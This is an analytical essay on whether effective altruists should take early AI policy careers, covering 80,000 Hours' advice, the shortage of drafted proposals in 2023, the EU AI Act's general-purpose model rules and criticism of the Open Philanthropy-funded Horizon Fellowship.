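80,000 Hours published many of the objections to its own advice. In 2019, its *The case for building expertise to work on US AI policy* called the path "high-risk, high-reward". The full article, as revised in 2023, explains why 80,000 Hours expected the median entrant to have little social impact. An official has to be in the right office at the right time, which takes either luck or correctly predicting, well in advance, how agencies will settle their disputes over jurisdiction. They also need the right expertise and the foresight to take the right action.

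Other conditions are outside anyone's control. There has to be a moment when a decision has lasting effects, and cooperation between companies or states has to be difficult but possible, because an official makes no difference if they would cooperate anyway or never would. 80,000 Hours also admitted that it did not know how much concern about the long-term effects of AI would help someone make better decisions than a typical talented official. This is a large concession, because the case for sending concerned people into government depends on their making better decisions.

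Some people with policy experience thought the charity was too pessimistic. *Takeaways on US policy careers (part 1)*, which collects notes from talks by about a dozen policy professionals, disputes that such a career is a low-probability bet. One speaker had very plausibly secured billions of dollars for an important cause within a few months, money the government would not otherwise have spent. The speakers generally agreed that most of their work made little difference compared with what would have happened anyway, but that they occasionally found or created an opportunity to do something extremely valuable. According to the notes, people who are very well suited to the work can expect several large successes over a career. The notes include the caveat that organisers tend to invite successful people to speak, so the talks are better evidence that large successes happen than of how often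 they happen.

Party politics makes it harder to be in government at the right time. 80,000 Hours thought political appointees were likely to have the most influence over AI policy, but warned that serving one administration can damage a person's chances under the other party. 80,000 Hours' later review, *AI policy in the US government*, adds that for many posts even a past donation can tie someone to a party, and that jobs in Congress are nearly always partisan. Civil servants can stay through changes of government, but the review generally advises against starting in a low-level civil service job because promotion is slow. An entrant therefore had to choose between a slow route and one that depended on which party was in power. If each party holds the White House half the time, that dependence at least roughly halves an appointee's chance of being in office when a policy window opens.

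80,000 Hours repeated the warning after AI had become a popular subject, making it the title of *Many AI policy careers won't matter* (2026).

### Government or an AI company?

80,000 Hours generally thought that people who could get a policy job at a leading AI company should choose it over an equally senior one in Washington. The companies were building the systems, so in the short term they mattered more than the government. They also had fewer senior staff, which gave each one more influence. An official might spend years on unrelated issues to earn promotion, whereas company staff could work on AI from the start. The charity expected that company staff could move into government fairly easily later if the government took a more active role.

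The charity became more cautious about this advice. It published *Should you work at a frontier AI company* in June 2023 and revised the article in 2024, after events had made the charity more worried about the companies. Its verdict was "it's complicated". Most jobs at such a company speed up the development of systems that might cause a catastrophe. Jobs in safety, security and governance are less likely to do so, and the charity still ranked some of them among the best available. It also said the companies had been instrumental in bringing about the US executive order on AI.

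Moving from an AI company to government may be harder than the earlier advice implied. An employer that values independence may distrust someone who still owns company shares. Until May 2024, OpenAI used financial incentives to get departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise it. High pay makes some people stay longer than they think they should, and social pressure from colleagues can change their view of the risks. A company post thus avoids the wait for promotion in government but may reduce the trust that an adviser needs when a policy window opens.

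### Influence in support of the wrong policy

Flynn had warned in 2017 that a bad law would be hard to undo. Many people who worked on AI safety at the time went further and opposed approaching officials at all. Freitas-Groff reported in *Some Answers about Policy Outreach on Artificial Intelligence* (2017) that the predominant view was that only research was useful for the moment and that even outreach to elites should wait. Like Flynn, they thought there was little to ask for yet. They also thought regulation might restrict careful developers and leave careless ones to build the technology.

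80,000 Hours' *Ways people trying to do good accidentally make things worse* made the same point about new fields in general, arguing that in a "fragile" field the possible harm can be as large as the possible good, or larger. The charity's announcement of the article, *New article* (2018), said this applies especially to the first people to enter a field, because they have an outsized effect on its reputation and on who joins later, and some of their decisions may be impossible to reverse. The neglect that made AI policy attractive to effective altruists therefore also made mistakes in it more damaging.

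Working in government adds to the danger because, as 80,000 Hours notes, a harmful policy is much harder to reverse than a misguided think-tank report. It cites the opioid laws that Congress passed in 2016 and 2018, which mainly addressed prescriptions while illegally produced fentanyl was driving the increase in deaths. That increase continued through 2022. An official might also make AI safety look like one party's cause, or give the false impression that the risks are under control.

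The formula for the bet counts every changed result as a success. If an official who changes the result instead makes it better 60% of the time and worse 40% of the time, by equal amounts, the expected benefit is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 of what the formula gives. A 1-in-1,000 chance of changing the result is then worth the same as a 1-in-5,000 chance of improving it with no risk of making it worse. If the change is equally likely to be better or worse, the expected benefit is zero.

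Heavy tails make this worse, because the extreme outcomes can be bad as well as good. A reader of the debate reminded Pace that small groups of passionate people have often changed the world for the worse, and gave the example of the Black Hand, the Serbian secret society whose plotting helped start the First World War.

Staying out of government does not remove the risk, however, because somebody else will hold the post and may be wrong more often. The objection is strongest against lobbying early for a particular law, and weaker against taking a post, learning how the agency works and stopping obviously bad proposals.

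### Would governments listen to more senior advisers?

Some sceptics doubted that even well-placed advisers would achieve much. Nate Soares, who led the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian AI safety organisation, made this case in October 2022, a few weeks before ChatGPT appeared. Many hoped that a "warning shot", a disaster serious enough to frighten people but not to destroy them, would make governments act sensibly. *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much* (Soares, 2022) treated COVID-19 as a test of that hope. Early in 2021 Soares had advised effective altruists to practise for AI policy by working on government policy towards biological risks. The obvious target was gain-of-function research, which can make pathogens more dangerous. Soares wrote that the advocates had achieved "approximately nothing", even after a pandemic had killed millions. Yet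 only a few researchers had a stake in continuing gain-of-function research, whereas enormous commercial interests favour rapid progress in AI.

Soares had some sympathy with the reply that these advisers were too young and too little known, and might get much more done if another pandemic came in twenty years, when they would be much more senior. But Soares doubted that good advisers have much real influence at any age, and wished for a decisive way to test this.

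Readers disputed the test. One listed threats that governments had acted on vigorously, including the 2001 terrorist attacks, the year-2000 computer bug and the poorly secured nuclear weapons of the former Soviet Union. Another wrote that activists outside effective altruism normally allow six to ten years for a major reform. A third described how $30 billion for pandemic preparedness had disappeared from President Biden's spending plans. Its supporters apparently had enough contacts in the administration to get the money onto the agenda, but not enough power to protect it from competing interests. We cannot tell from COVID-19 alone whether governments ignore good advice or the advisers were too junior. But the loss of the $30 billion suggests that knowing the right officials is not enough when a decision also needs votes.

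### One career and three possible windows

The formula for the bet can show how much the date of the window matters. Suppose a person joins the US government this year and a window is certain to open after 5, 10 or 20 years, so that the first factor is 1. The chance of being in the right office stays at 0.10, and a senior official's chance of changing the result stays at 0.20. The chance of being senior is 1% after 5 years, 3% after 10, and 8% from year 20 until retirement in year 40. These percentages are illustrative, but they average just under 6% over the career, which matches the estimate from 80,000 Hours.

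| Window opens after | Chance of being senior | Chance of changing the result, if only senior officials can | Same chance, if junior staff are a tenth as effective |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 years | 0.01 | 0.0002 (1 in 5,000) | 0.0022 (1 in 460) |
| 10 years | 0.03 | 0.0006 (1 in 1,700) | 0.0025 (1 in 390) |
| 20 years | 0.08 | 0.0016 (1 in 625) | 0.0034 (1 in 290) |

If only senior officials count, the person is eight times as likely to change the result after 20 years as after 5. This difference comes entirely from premise 3, that trust and seniority take years to build, because nothing else in the calculation changes.

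An early start is worth less if junior staff have more influence. In the last column, junior staff in the right office have a 0.02 chance of changing the result, so someone who joined on the day the window opened would have an overall chance of 0.0020. Starting five years earlier would raise that chance by only 9%, and starting twenty years earlier would raise it by 72%.

Premise 5 could also cancel the gain. If twenty years of recruiting like-minded people reduced a senior official's chance of changing the result from 0.20 to 0.025, the eightfold advantage in the third column would disappear. Soares's doubt applies to that chance too, since an adviser who is ignored at 30 may be no more effective at 50.

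In 2018 nobody knew the date, so the value of the career depended on a forecast. If only senior officials are counted, someone who gave the three dates probabilities of 70%, 20% and 10%, earliest first, would have put the overall chance of success at about 1 in 2,400. Someone who reversed those probabilities would have put it at about 1 in 800. Ngo and Pace could therefore have valued the same job three times differently just because their timelines differed.

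For someone who joined in 2018, the timing of ChatGPT's release was close to the least favourable row of the table. How much that matters depends on how soon the important decisions followed. 80,000 Hours notes that Congress passed the PATRIOT Act six weeks after the attacks of September 2001, but took nine years to restrict cigarette advertising after the Surgeon General linked smoking to lung cancer. Only people already in place could have helped within six weeks, whereas nine years was long enough for someone new to the subject to become an expert.

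## The case for preparing proposals and public support instead

A government that acts within weeks of a shock has little time to invent a policy. The Justice Department, for example, had asked Congress for several of the PATRIOT Act's powers before September 2001, without success. The economist Milton Friedman thought change usually happens this way, with politicians in a crisis reaching for ideas that are already available. If he was right, someone who has spent years getting into the right office but has no worked-out proposal will have little to offer when a policy window opens, while an outsider with a proposal may be able to influence policy without holding office.

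### Friedman and the Institute of Economic Affairs

Friedman argued in the preface to the 1982 edition of *Capitalism and Freedom* that only a crisis, real or perceived, produces real change, and that people with unpopular ideas should develop alternatives and keep them alive until "the politically impossible becomes the politically inevitable". His own proposal for floating exchange rates is an example. He made the case for them in 1953, and the big economies adopted them twenty years later, when the system of fixed rates broke down. But the idea also had a supporter in government, George Shultz, who was US Treasury secretary in 1973 and had been Friedman's colleague at the University of Chicago.

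Friedman's preface appeared too late to have guided the Institute of Economic Affairs in influencing Margaret Thatcher, as Ngo thought it had. The institute, the standard example of preparing ideas for a crisis, opened in 1955, and Thatcher had been prime minister for three years when the preface appeared. The institute's founder, the businessman Antony Fisher, credited the strategy to the economist Friedrich Hayek. Fisher said Hayek advised him against going into Parliament and recommended winning over intellectuals, whom politicians would eventually follow.

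The institute's effect is harder to judge. A Labour government announced targets for the money supply during the sterling crisis of 1976, so one of the ideas associated with Thatcher had reached the Treasury before she became prime minister. That fits Friedman's claim about crises rather well, but it makes the institute's influence on her look less decisive. The ideas also needed someone to promote them in politics. Keith Joseph, a former Conservative minister who knew the institute's work, founded a second think tank with Thatcher in 1974 and argued for free-market policies inside the party.

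Flynn's advice to hold back detailed proposals was nearly the opposite of Friedman's. The two conflict less if drafting is separate from lobbying, since a researcher can write a bill without publishing or promoting it. But anyone can use a published draft, including a frightened minister who has not read the caveats. Friedman, unlike Flynn, was confident about what to ask for, so he could accept that risk.

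### Why so little was ready in 2023

By the middle of 2023, governments were paying attention to AI. Ras1513 had read LessWrong, a discussion site popular with people who worry about AI, for at least ten years before writing a first post there, *Why was the AI Alignment community so unprepared for this moment?* (2023). Ras1513 asked why people working on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the aims that people intend, had not prepared media training, accessible explanations, policy advocates and political contacts in advance. Ras1513 thought twenty years was long enough to train a generation for key policy posts, as the Federalist Society had done for conservative lawyers in the United States.

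Many of the replies argued that the field had too few people. One commenter wrote that it had been tiny until the year before, and asked what its few members should have done differently. Jason Matheny, for instance, had helped to write a national AI strategy in 2016 and founded a Washington research centre in 2018. A former junior researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute recalled dozens of topics that each deserved a whole organisation but got about a fifth of one junior person's time. Around 2019 the institute's staff had discussed a growing rift between AI ethics and AI safety researchers, which seemed likely to become a public quarrel once AI was in the news. They had some simple ideas for healing it, such as visits to each other's conferences, but nobody had time to organise them.

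The commenter who had described the tiny field also doubted that plans written in advance would have stayed useful. Nobody could know early on what to ask for or which arguments to answer, the commenter argued, so a plan "would go stale every couple of years". This is a good objection to copying Friedman. His proposals on exchange rates needed little revision between 1953 and 1973, but a rule based on how much computing power a developer uses can be outdated by the time a committee considers it.

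A reply to that comment is almost certainly by Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, because it responds to a remark about Shah's own career. Shah had expected alignment to become a mainstream subject and the quality of debate to fall. Not feeling gifted at persuading the public, Shah had planned to advise people who made important decisions, and had joined a company largely for that reason. This was a version of early positioning, in industry rather than government, and Shah thought it had gone well. But the change came more suddenly than expected, and with more warning Shah would have wanted the field to have more "huge asks" ready. Shah had assumed that the field's requests would grow gradually as more people became convinced.

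Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group in San Francisco, saw the surge coming. In 2022 Hendrycks expected AI systems to become good enough to threaten Google's search business, and noticed at a rich person's party that well-connected guests were getting anxious. Hendrycks cut back on technical work to write for wider audiences. One finished paper sat unpublished for months so that it could appear after the release of GPT-4, OpenAI's next big model. But a competition for short arguments about AI risk produced little usable material, and Hendrycks was still restructuring a general overview of the dangers in the spring of 2023, which suggests that a year's notice was barely enough to write an explanatory document and would not have been enough to draft a bill.

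Other commenters rejected the premise. One pointed out that well-known scientists had signed a public warning, newspapers were sympathetic, polls showed a receptive public, and the British government was paying for safety research. The commenter credited twenty years of groundwork for these developments, which came within months of the collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder had been a major donor to effective altruism. Another objected that preparation always looks obvious afterwards, when only one of many possible futures has happened, and Ras1513 added a note to the post conceding the point. Some recalled that until a few years earlier, many had expected a small group with a clever idea to build advanced AI almost in secret, which would have left little role for public policy.

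Ras1513 had also overlooked people who did not write on LessWrong. One commenter had been in Washington for about eighteen months, knew 10 to 20 people who worked mainly on AI policy, and had met perhaps 100 more. Most had started before 2022 and held ordinary jobs in think tanks or government. These are one person's estimates, but they suggest that a fair number of people had entered early enough to be in place when the window opened. The thread contains much less about what those people had ready to propose.

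### The argument about orphaned policies

Two years later, the complaint was instead that plenty of ideas existed but hardly anyone was turning them into bills or taking them to officials. Jason Green-Lowe, who led the Washington advocacy group Center for AI Policy, made this case in a series of seven posts, *An Activist View of AI Governance* (2025). The fifth, *Orphaned Policies*, lists eleven proposals that Green-Lowe thought were good but that nobody had adequately worked out or championed.

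The ideas on the list lacked details that a policy would need. Researchers had suggested in 2020 that AI companies should promise to share most of any enormous profits with humanity, but nobody had written the clause for a company's charter. Green-Lowe's own organisation wanted developers to carry insurance but never settled how much. Others had called for an international hotline for AI emergencies without saying who would staff it, or what the United States should do if China did not answer.

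Drafting a proposal forces someone to decide how it would work. Congressional staff kept asking the Center for AI Policy which department would run the new office in its model bill. Staff at the obvious candidate, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, explained that the institute wrote technical standards, was not a regulator and did not want to enforce safety rules. The group settled on a new office in the Commerce Department, an arrangement Senator Mitt Romney also proposed in December 2024. Writing a useful proposal thus required knowing how agencies work. Advocates of government careers had said people would learn this inside government, but in this case outsiders learned it by asking.

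Green-Lowe also used public websites and LinkedIn pages to count people working on AI governance in the United States, and found 202.5 full-time researchers and 55.75 full-time advocates, or 3.6 researchers for every advocate. The count left out the ten people at the Center for AI Policy, which was about to run out of money. Adding all ten as advocates lowers the ratio to about 3.1. The count also left out government employees, so it describes the division of labour outside government and cannot show whether the movement had put too many or too few people inside it.

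The argument for reversing the ratio is partly arithmetic. Research on governance mostly does good by making advocates more effective, so its value depends on how many advocates there are to use it. Suppose that each researcher makes every advocate 1% more effective. With *A* advocates and *R* researchers, their total effect is

*A* × (1 + 0.01*R*).

The table applies this illustrative formula to the 258 or so people in the count, taking the work of one unaided advocate as 1.

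| Division of staff | Advocates | Researchers | Total effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| As counted in 2025 | 56 | 203 | 169 |
| Equal | 129 | 129 | 296 |
| Best under the formula | 179 | 79 | 321 |

However much research helps, the formula never favours having more researchers than advocates, so changing the 1% does not justify the existing division. But the formula assumes that the hundredth advocate achieves as much as the first, which is doubtful when they all want to see the same few committee members. It also assumes that they are asking for the right thing. If research is needed to tell good proposals from harmful ones, cutting it could lead advocates to do a lot of harm instead of a little good.

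One reader objected to the list of orphans on related grounds, arguing that a field should produce many more ideas than drafts because a few policies probably account for most of the benefit and some promising ones turn out to be useless or harmful. On this view, most orphaned policies were rightly left undrafted. Green-Lowe answered in *Shift Resources to Advocacy Now* (2025) that the field already knew enough to favour some modest rules, such as requiring a developer to consult an auditor, insurer or regulator before releasing a very expensive model. The post notes that Muehlhauser, who had found so little agreement in 2021, wrote in 2023 that "much has changed" and tentatively backed some policies. To keep its rules from going out of date, the Center for AI Policy's bill would have created an office to revise its technical thresholds.

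Green-Lowe was less sympathetic to the argument that advocacy should wait until the movement had enough senior political figures. The post argues that willpower, flexibility and money could solve that shortage. If so, premise 3 of the case for early positioning is weaker than it looks, because an organisation can hire someone who already has twenty years of contacts instead of waiting for a graduate to build them. A hired lobbyist can learn one bill, though they may not understand advanced AI or care much about it.

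Some evidence suggests that newcomers without contacts can at least get a hearing. *Why does LW not put much more focus on AI governance* (2025) reports that one person with no existing network did political outreach and persuaded a third of those approached to take the risk of extinction from AI seriously. That counts against premise 4, that officials turn to people they already know. But a politician gives up very little by agreeing that a risk is serious, and trust built over a long acquaintance may matter more when the request is for a vote.

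A commenter on *Shift Resources to Advocacy Now* argued that advocates had already done damage by working with whoever was in power. In the commenter's account, they had taken technical proposals to the Biden administration, and its adoption of some of them turned Republicans against a subject that had been fairly neutral. Green-Lowe thought the hostility was shallow, and blamed advocates for backing an executive order with no Republican support instead of bills with sponsors from both parties. Green-Lowe said the Center for AI Policy's own strategy was to get legislation ready, talk to people about it and prepare for a crisis, which is very close to Friedman's strategy.

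Green-Lowe had an interest in the conclusion, since most large AI safety funders had turned down the Center for AI Policy and the series opened with an appeal for donations. That is a reason to discount the estimate of how badly advocates needed money, but not the observation that the bills and charter clauses were missing, which anyone could refute by producing one.

### Who kept general-purpose models in the EU AI Act?

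The European Union's AI Act is a rare case of a proposal that was prepared before the late-2022 surge and whose outcome is known. The European Commission's draft of April 2021 regulated AI mainly by use, with strict rules for purposes such as hiring, but a model that can write code, answer questions and translate has no single use. The Council, which represents the member states, first added general-purpose systems to the text in order to exempt them. Its draft wording, reproduced in *How do they define general purpose AI systems?*, stated that such systems "should not be considered as having an intended purpose".

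The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that works on catastrophic risks from technology, opened a Brussels office in mid-2021. According to NEWS.am, the office had a team of three, including Brakel, a former Dutch diplomat. The first paper listed in the institute's *EU AI Act* is a position paper from August 2021. A year later, its *General Purpose AI and the AI Act* (2022) recommended changes to particular articles, and a joint letter with other civil society groups followed that October. ChatGPT came out the next month. According to *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act*, ChatGPT's popularity set off a debate about whether such systems needed their own laws. By then the institute had been making its case for over a year.

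People with worries very different from extinction also wanted the EU AI Act to cover general-purpose AI. The AI Now Institute's *GPAI is high risk, should not be excluded from EU AI Act* announced a brief with more than 50 signatories, written by researchers including Timnit Gebru, a prominent critic of effective altruism. Somebody would have fought for these rules even without the people who feared extinction, so that group made less difference than you would infer from the dates alone.

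The rules were nearly dropped in November 2023, when France, Germany and Italy objected to them, as did two European AI companies, Mistral and Aleph Alpha. Negotiators still reached a deal on 8 December. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #29*, the deal required developers to assess and reduce risks from all general-purpose systems, with further duties for those trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations.

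The argument over credit began a week later, when *EU policymakers reach an agreement on the AI Act* (tlevin, 2023) explained the deal for readers worried about catastrophe. tlevin worked on Open Philanthropy's AI policy team, covering European matters among others. A commenter called Akash replied that the post had left out the politics. Campaigners, including the physicist Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute and the writer Gary Marcus, had fought to save the rules through open letters, opinion pieces, private lobbying and public accusations against industry lobbyists. Akash concluded that many readers would do more good through advocacy than research, and that Open Philanthropy had encouraged too much research. tlevin agreed that advocacy had mattered, but thought it "far from clear" that anyone should have moved effort out of policy research or the work on the ground in Brussels.

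Neither produced testimony from a negotiator, and Akash admitted that the effect of any one campaign is hard to know. The Future of Life Institute did quiet work and public campaigning at the same time, so their effects can't be separated in this case. In a later comment, tlevin described the two as complementary, saying that the institute's public letter calling for a pause in AI development had given policymakers context that made their conversations with a quieter group, The Future Society, more productive.

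The sequence of events supports a more limited conclusion, that early drafting put the issue in front of legislators before the public cared, and public attention then made it harder to drop. A narrower version of the rules, which placed the heaviest duties on the most powerful models, was easier for reluctant governments to accept. The known participants on the movement's side were mostly lobbyists and campaigners, so this is better evidence for starting early than for starting inside government. Even a specialist funder could be late, since tlevin reports recognizing the Act's relevance to the most worrying future systems only in the second quarter of 2023.

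Knowledgeable people inside institutions became more important once the proposal for the AI Act had succeeded. *EU policymakers reach an agreement on the AI Act* explains that the text left much of the detail to a new AI Office, national authorities and standard-setting bodies. The same text could lead to serious safety tests or expensive paperwork, depending on who wrote the standards.

### Telling a shortage of people from a shortage of proposals

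The two explanations predict different things about what happened while the window was open.

| Evidence | If proposals were scarcer | If people were scarcer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Contact with officials | Officials asked specialists they trusted for a plan, and the specialists had none | Specialists had a plan and could not get it to anyone with authority |
| Measures adopted | Mostly those with a draft from before November 2022, whoever promoted them | Mostly those with an ally in the responsible office, even if the draft came later |
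| Finished drafts that failed | Few | Many |

Dates matter here as much as counts. Someone who knows what a bill should do can write a short one within weeks, so there may still be time to draft it if the window stays open for a year. Working out what the bill should do can take much longer, as Flynn and Muehlhauser found, and so can earning an official's trust. An investigator would want to know when each idea was ready, when its supporters first met the official who adopted it, and whether that official already had a rival plan.

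Studying only the measures that passed is not enough, because most of them probably had both a draft and an ally. Failures are more informative. The Center for AI Policy had a finished bill and staff to promote it, but Congress did not pass it, so the bill evidently needed more than a written text. However, an outsider can't easily tell whether a bill failed because it lacked an ally on the right committee or because too few voters cared about it.

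## The case that a funded network inside government damages trust

Congressional offices that want someone who understands AI often cannot pay enough to hire one. Since 2022 the Horizon Fellowship has trained specialists, helped them find places in government offices and think tanks, and paid their salaries, at first with money from Open Philanthropy. Some critics object to this arrangement whatever the fellows recommend, because they think a private donor with views about AI rules should not pay people who help to write them. If officials come to agree, the network will lose the trust that entering government early was supposed to build.

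### How the Horizon Fellowship works

Remco Zwetsloot co-founded the Horizon Institute for Public Service, the non-profit that runs the fellowship, and explained its origins in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023). While recruiting for a Georgetown University think tank in 2019, he kept meeting people who knew AI well but had no experience of policy. Hiring them was risky, and it was often easier to hire policy people and teach them some AI. Open Philanthropy agreed to incubate a fellowship as a trial and gave almost $3 million for the 2022 class.

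Fellows get about ten weeks of part-time, mostly online training in how Washington works. They then talk to possible hosts, and if a fellow and a host choose each other, Horizon pays the fellow to work there full time for one or two years. Most fellows earned $105,000 a year in 2023. Zwetsloot did not want to pay much more, because higher pay would attract people who would never accept a government salary afterwards. By July 2026, pay ranged from $78,000 for junior fellows to over $190,000 for senior ones, according to Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026).

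*Senior Program Associate (Accelerator & Fellowship)* (2026), a January recruitment notice from the Horizon Institute for Public Service, reports more than 80 fellows placed since 2022 and another 35 to follow in 2026. It also credits the fellowship with helping "100+" experts into policy roles, perhaps because it counts some of the new class. Either way, the total should be about 115 by the end of 2026. 80,000 Hours had wanted about 200 entrants, so this one programme would have supplied more than half of them in five years if every fellow shared the charity's concerns. Horizon says not all of them do, and some work on biotechnology.

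The money is harder to trace than the people. Grantable's profile *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, compiled from tax filings, records $30.1 million in grants to Horizon between 2022 and 2024. The largest donor is Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, who are also Open Philanthropy's main funders.

| Funder | Amount | Year | Original donor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
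| Good Ventures | $11.8 million | 2023 | Moskovitz and Tuna |
| National Philanthropic Trust | $7.5 million | 2024 | not public |
| Silicon Valley Community Foundation | $6.5 million | 2022 | not public |
| Eight others | $4.3 million | 2022–2024 | various |

The second and third funders manage donor-advised funds, which let people give without being named in the filings. Moskovitz and Tuna's known share is 39%. Open Philanthropy has also made grants through the Silicon Valley foundation, and if the foundation's whole grant came from Moskovitz and Tuna, their share would be 61%. Horizon accepts no government or corporate money, according to fundsforNGOs, a donor directory.

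### Politico's investigation and the conflict of interest

On 13 October 2023 Politico published Brendan Bordelon's investigation of what its headline called a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers. Lazzaro (2023) summarised it in Fortune, in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*. Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Chuck Schumer, the Senate majority leader, was then leading an inquiry into how to regulate AI, and the three senators helping him most each had one of these fellows working on AI or a closely related subject. So did Senator Richard Blumenthal, who had recently unveiled a plan to license AI developers and whose fellow had come directly from OpenAI.

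Critics mainly complained that the funder had ties to the companies Congress was considering regulating. Open Philanthropy had committed $30 million to OpenAI in 2017, and Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic, another leading AI company, in 2021. Holden Karnofsky, long one of Open Philanthropy's leaders, had sat on OpenAI's board and is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, called it "a conflict of interest" for the AI industry to insert staff into Congress who might write the laws for its own field, as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*.

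Horizon replied that it takes no policy positions, does not screen applicants for their views, and leaves fellows' work entirely to their hosts. Zwetsloot said Horizon's written fundraising policy requires it to refuse donors who appear to want particular policy outcomes. He also doubted that former employees of AI companies were loyal to them, since some had become quite critical because of what they had seen there. Mike Levine, a spokesman for Open Philanthropy, described the foundation and Horizon as separate. According to The New American, a right-wing magazine that drew on Politico's article, Levine said Horizon's founders had run the fellowship as consultants only until they could set up their own organisation, and denied that the foundation had a say in screening, training or placing fellows.

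Stretton's wording is a little imprecise, because a foundation, not the AI industry, was paying the fellows. Moskovitz's stake in Anthropic makes that distinction less reassuring. The replies are persuasive that donors do not give fellows orders, since nobody has produced an instruction from a donor to a fellow. But a donor can still affect what fellows think through who applies. An advertisement for the *2026 Horizon Fellowship* on an effective altruism website lists building career capital among the benefits. Suppose that a third of applicants come from the movement and that they are twice as likely as the others to get in, because they have read more about AI policy. They will fill half the places even if nobody asks about their opinions. Horizon does recruit more widely than that, and Rutgers University is among the universities that have advertised the fellowship to their students. Some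 fellows have published essays against the apocalyptic view of AI and against heavy regulation.

Horizon's defence is also hard to reconcile with the case for early positioning. Muehlhauser, at Open Philanthropy, had wanted credible people in place for decisions about catastrophic risk. If fellows hold all sorts of views and do whatever their hosts ask, the programme gives Congress better-informed staff but may not add many of the people Muehlhauser wanted. If it does add many, the critics are right that one donor's outlook has influenced who advises on AI. A funder could still sincerely prefer a neutral programme, believing that officials who understand AI will come to worry about it without prompting.

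### Present harms and the licensing of AI companies

Critics in Politico's reporting also feared the fellows would draw attention away from harm AI was already doing, such as discrimination in hiring. They thought a Congress busy with distant catastrophes would delay rules that would immediately restrict technology companies. Zwetsloot answered that people who worry about AI disagree over which risks to put first, and that Horizon leaves this to the fellows and their hosts. One fellow had worked on auditing AI tools for equity, the kind of work the critics wanted more of. But one example does not show how most fellows spent their time, nor does the presence of fellows in important offices show that they caused senators to neglect anything. Testing this would require comparing the bills and hearings of offices that had a fellow with those of similar offices that did not.

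Deborah Raji, who studies how to audit AI systems, argued that only some companies could meet the demands of a licensing regime. "It concentrates existing monopolies and entrenches them even further," she said. The reasoning is that much of the cost of a licence is the same for a large company as for a small one. OpenAI's revenue was running at $1.3 billion a year in October 2023. If a licence had cost $13 million a year, it would have taken 1% of OpenAI's revenue and half the revenue of a start-up bringing in $26 million.

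Levine told Politico that, on the contrary, rules for the most powerful models would impose costs on companies with vast resources, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, but exempt start-ups and independent researchers building less dangerous systems. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist who helped write the White House's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, disagreed. He expected any limit on who may work on risky AI to favour the companies already in the lead.

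Whether licensing protects the leaders depends on where the law sets the threshold. If everyone needs a licence, Raji's argument holds. If only the largest models need one, a small start-up gains a little from the exemption, as Levine expected, but bears the full burden of licensing once it has grown enough to challenge the leaders. A well-designed threshold therefore protects small companies and may still protect the largest ones from their nearest rivals. That drawback might be acceptable if licensing prevents a catastrophe, but people with a financial interest in one of the leaders are badly placed to tell Congress so.

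Congress probably did not need a fellow to suggest the idea. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had asked for a licensing agency at a Senate hearing that Blumenthal chaired on 16 May 2023. This supports the suspicion that licensing suited OpenAI, but it also means that Blumenthal had heard the proposal from the company itself.

### Other fellowships that donors pay for

Washington has had similar arrangements for decades. The American Association for the Advancement of Science has sent scientists to work in Congress since 1973, with scientific societies paying many of them. TechCongress, a newer programme for technologists, placed fellows with both a Democratic senator and a Republican member of the House in January 2026. Horizon helps fund both organisations. Cause IQ, which compiles data on non-profits, lists Horizon grants of $240,000 to TechCongress, $150,000 to the scientists' association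 and $543,982 to the Federation of American Scientists.

Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, is a closer comparison. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2024), technology executives helped fund dozens of science jobs in the Biden administration, and Schmidt used the same legal route to fund people in science offices. The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 allows universities and non-profits to lend staff to federal agencies while still paying them. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, saw advantages in these staff loans but reported in 2022 that the government's personnel office did not know how often agencies used them.

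Horizon is thus fairly ordinary in form, but less so in how much of its money came from one couple and in what else that couple funded. *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington* (Matsakis, 2023) put Open Philanthropy's spending on preventing harm from future AI at more than $330 million. Its grantees included the Center for a New American Security, a prominent think tank, and the Center for AI Safety, which had just registered its first lobbyist. A senator's office could therefore get its AI adviser and some of its outside advice from people with the same funder, and regard them as independent of each other. Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent nearly $69 million on federal lobbying in 2022, compared with the $2.66 million that Horizon spent in its first year as an independent organisation, but lobbyists have to register, and an office knows whom they work for.

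Disclosure would answer part of the objection. Horizon already publishes profiles of its fellows, so Lazzaro's word "covertly" is an overstatement. A rule requiring offices to list every externally paid adviser and the original donor would apply equally to Schmidt, the scientific societies and Horizon. It would not satisfy people who think donors should not pay public officials at all.

### FTX and Flynn's campaign

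The movement had lost a good deal of public trust before Politico looked into it. Sam Bankman-Fried's exchange, FTX, filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022, nineteen days before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The day before the filing, the staff of FTX's Future Fund, which had quickly become a large source of grants for work on AI risk, resigned and warned that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of its commitments. The policy window that writers had been telling people to prepare for began to open in the same month that one of the movement's largest donors lost his company. A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud a year later.

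The scandal's effect on officials' trust is much less well documented than the loss of money. Matsakis gives the example of Daniel Colson, who had once co-directed a project to start effective altruism groups at universities. He launched the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute in August 2023 and by October was trying to distance himself from the movement, evidently because he saw the association as a liability. Yet the institute had already met two dozen lawmakers, so even if the scandal reduced trust, it did not stop a new group whose founder had well-known ties to the movement from getting meetings.

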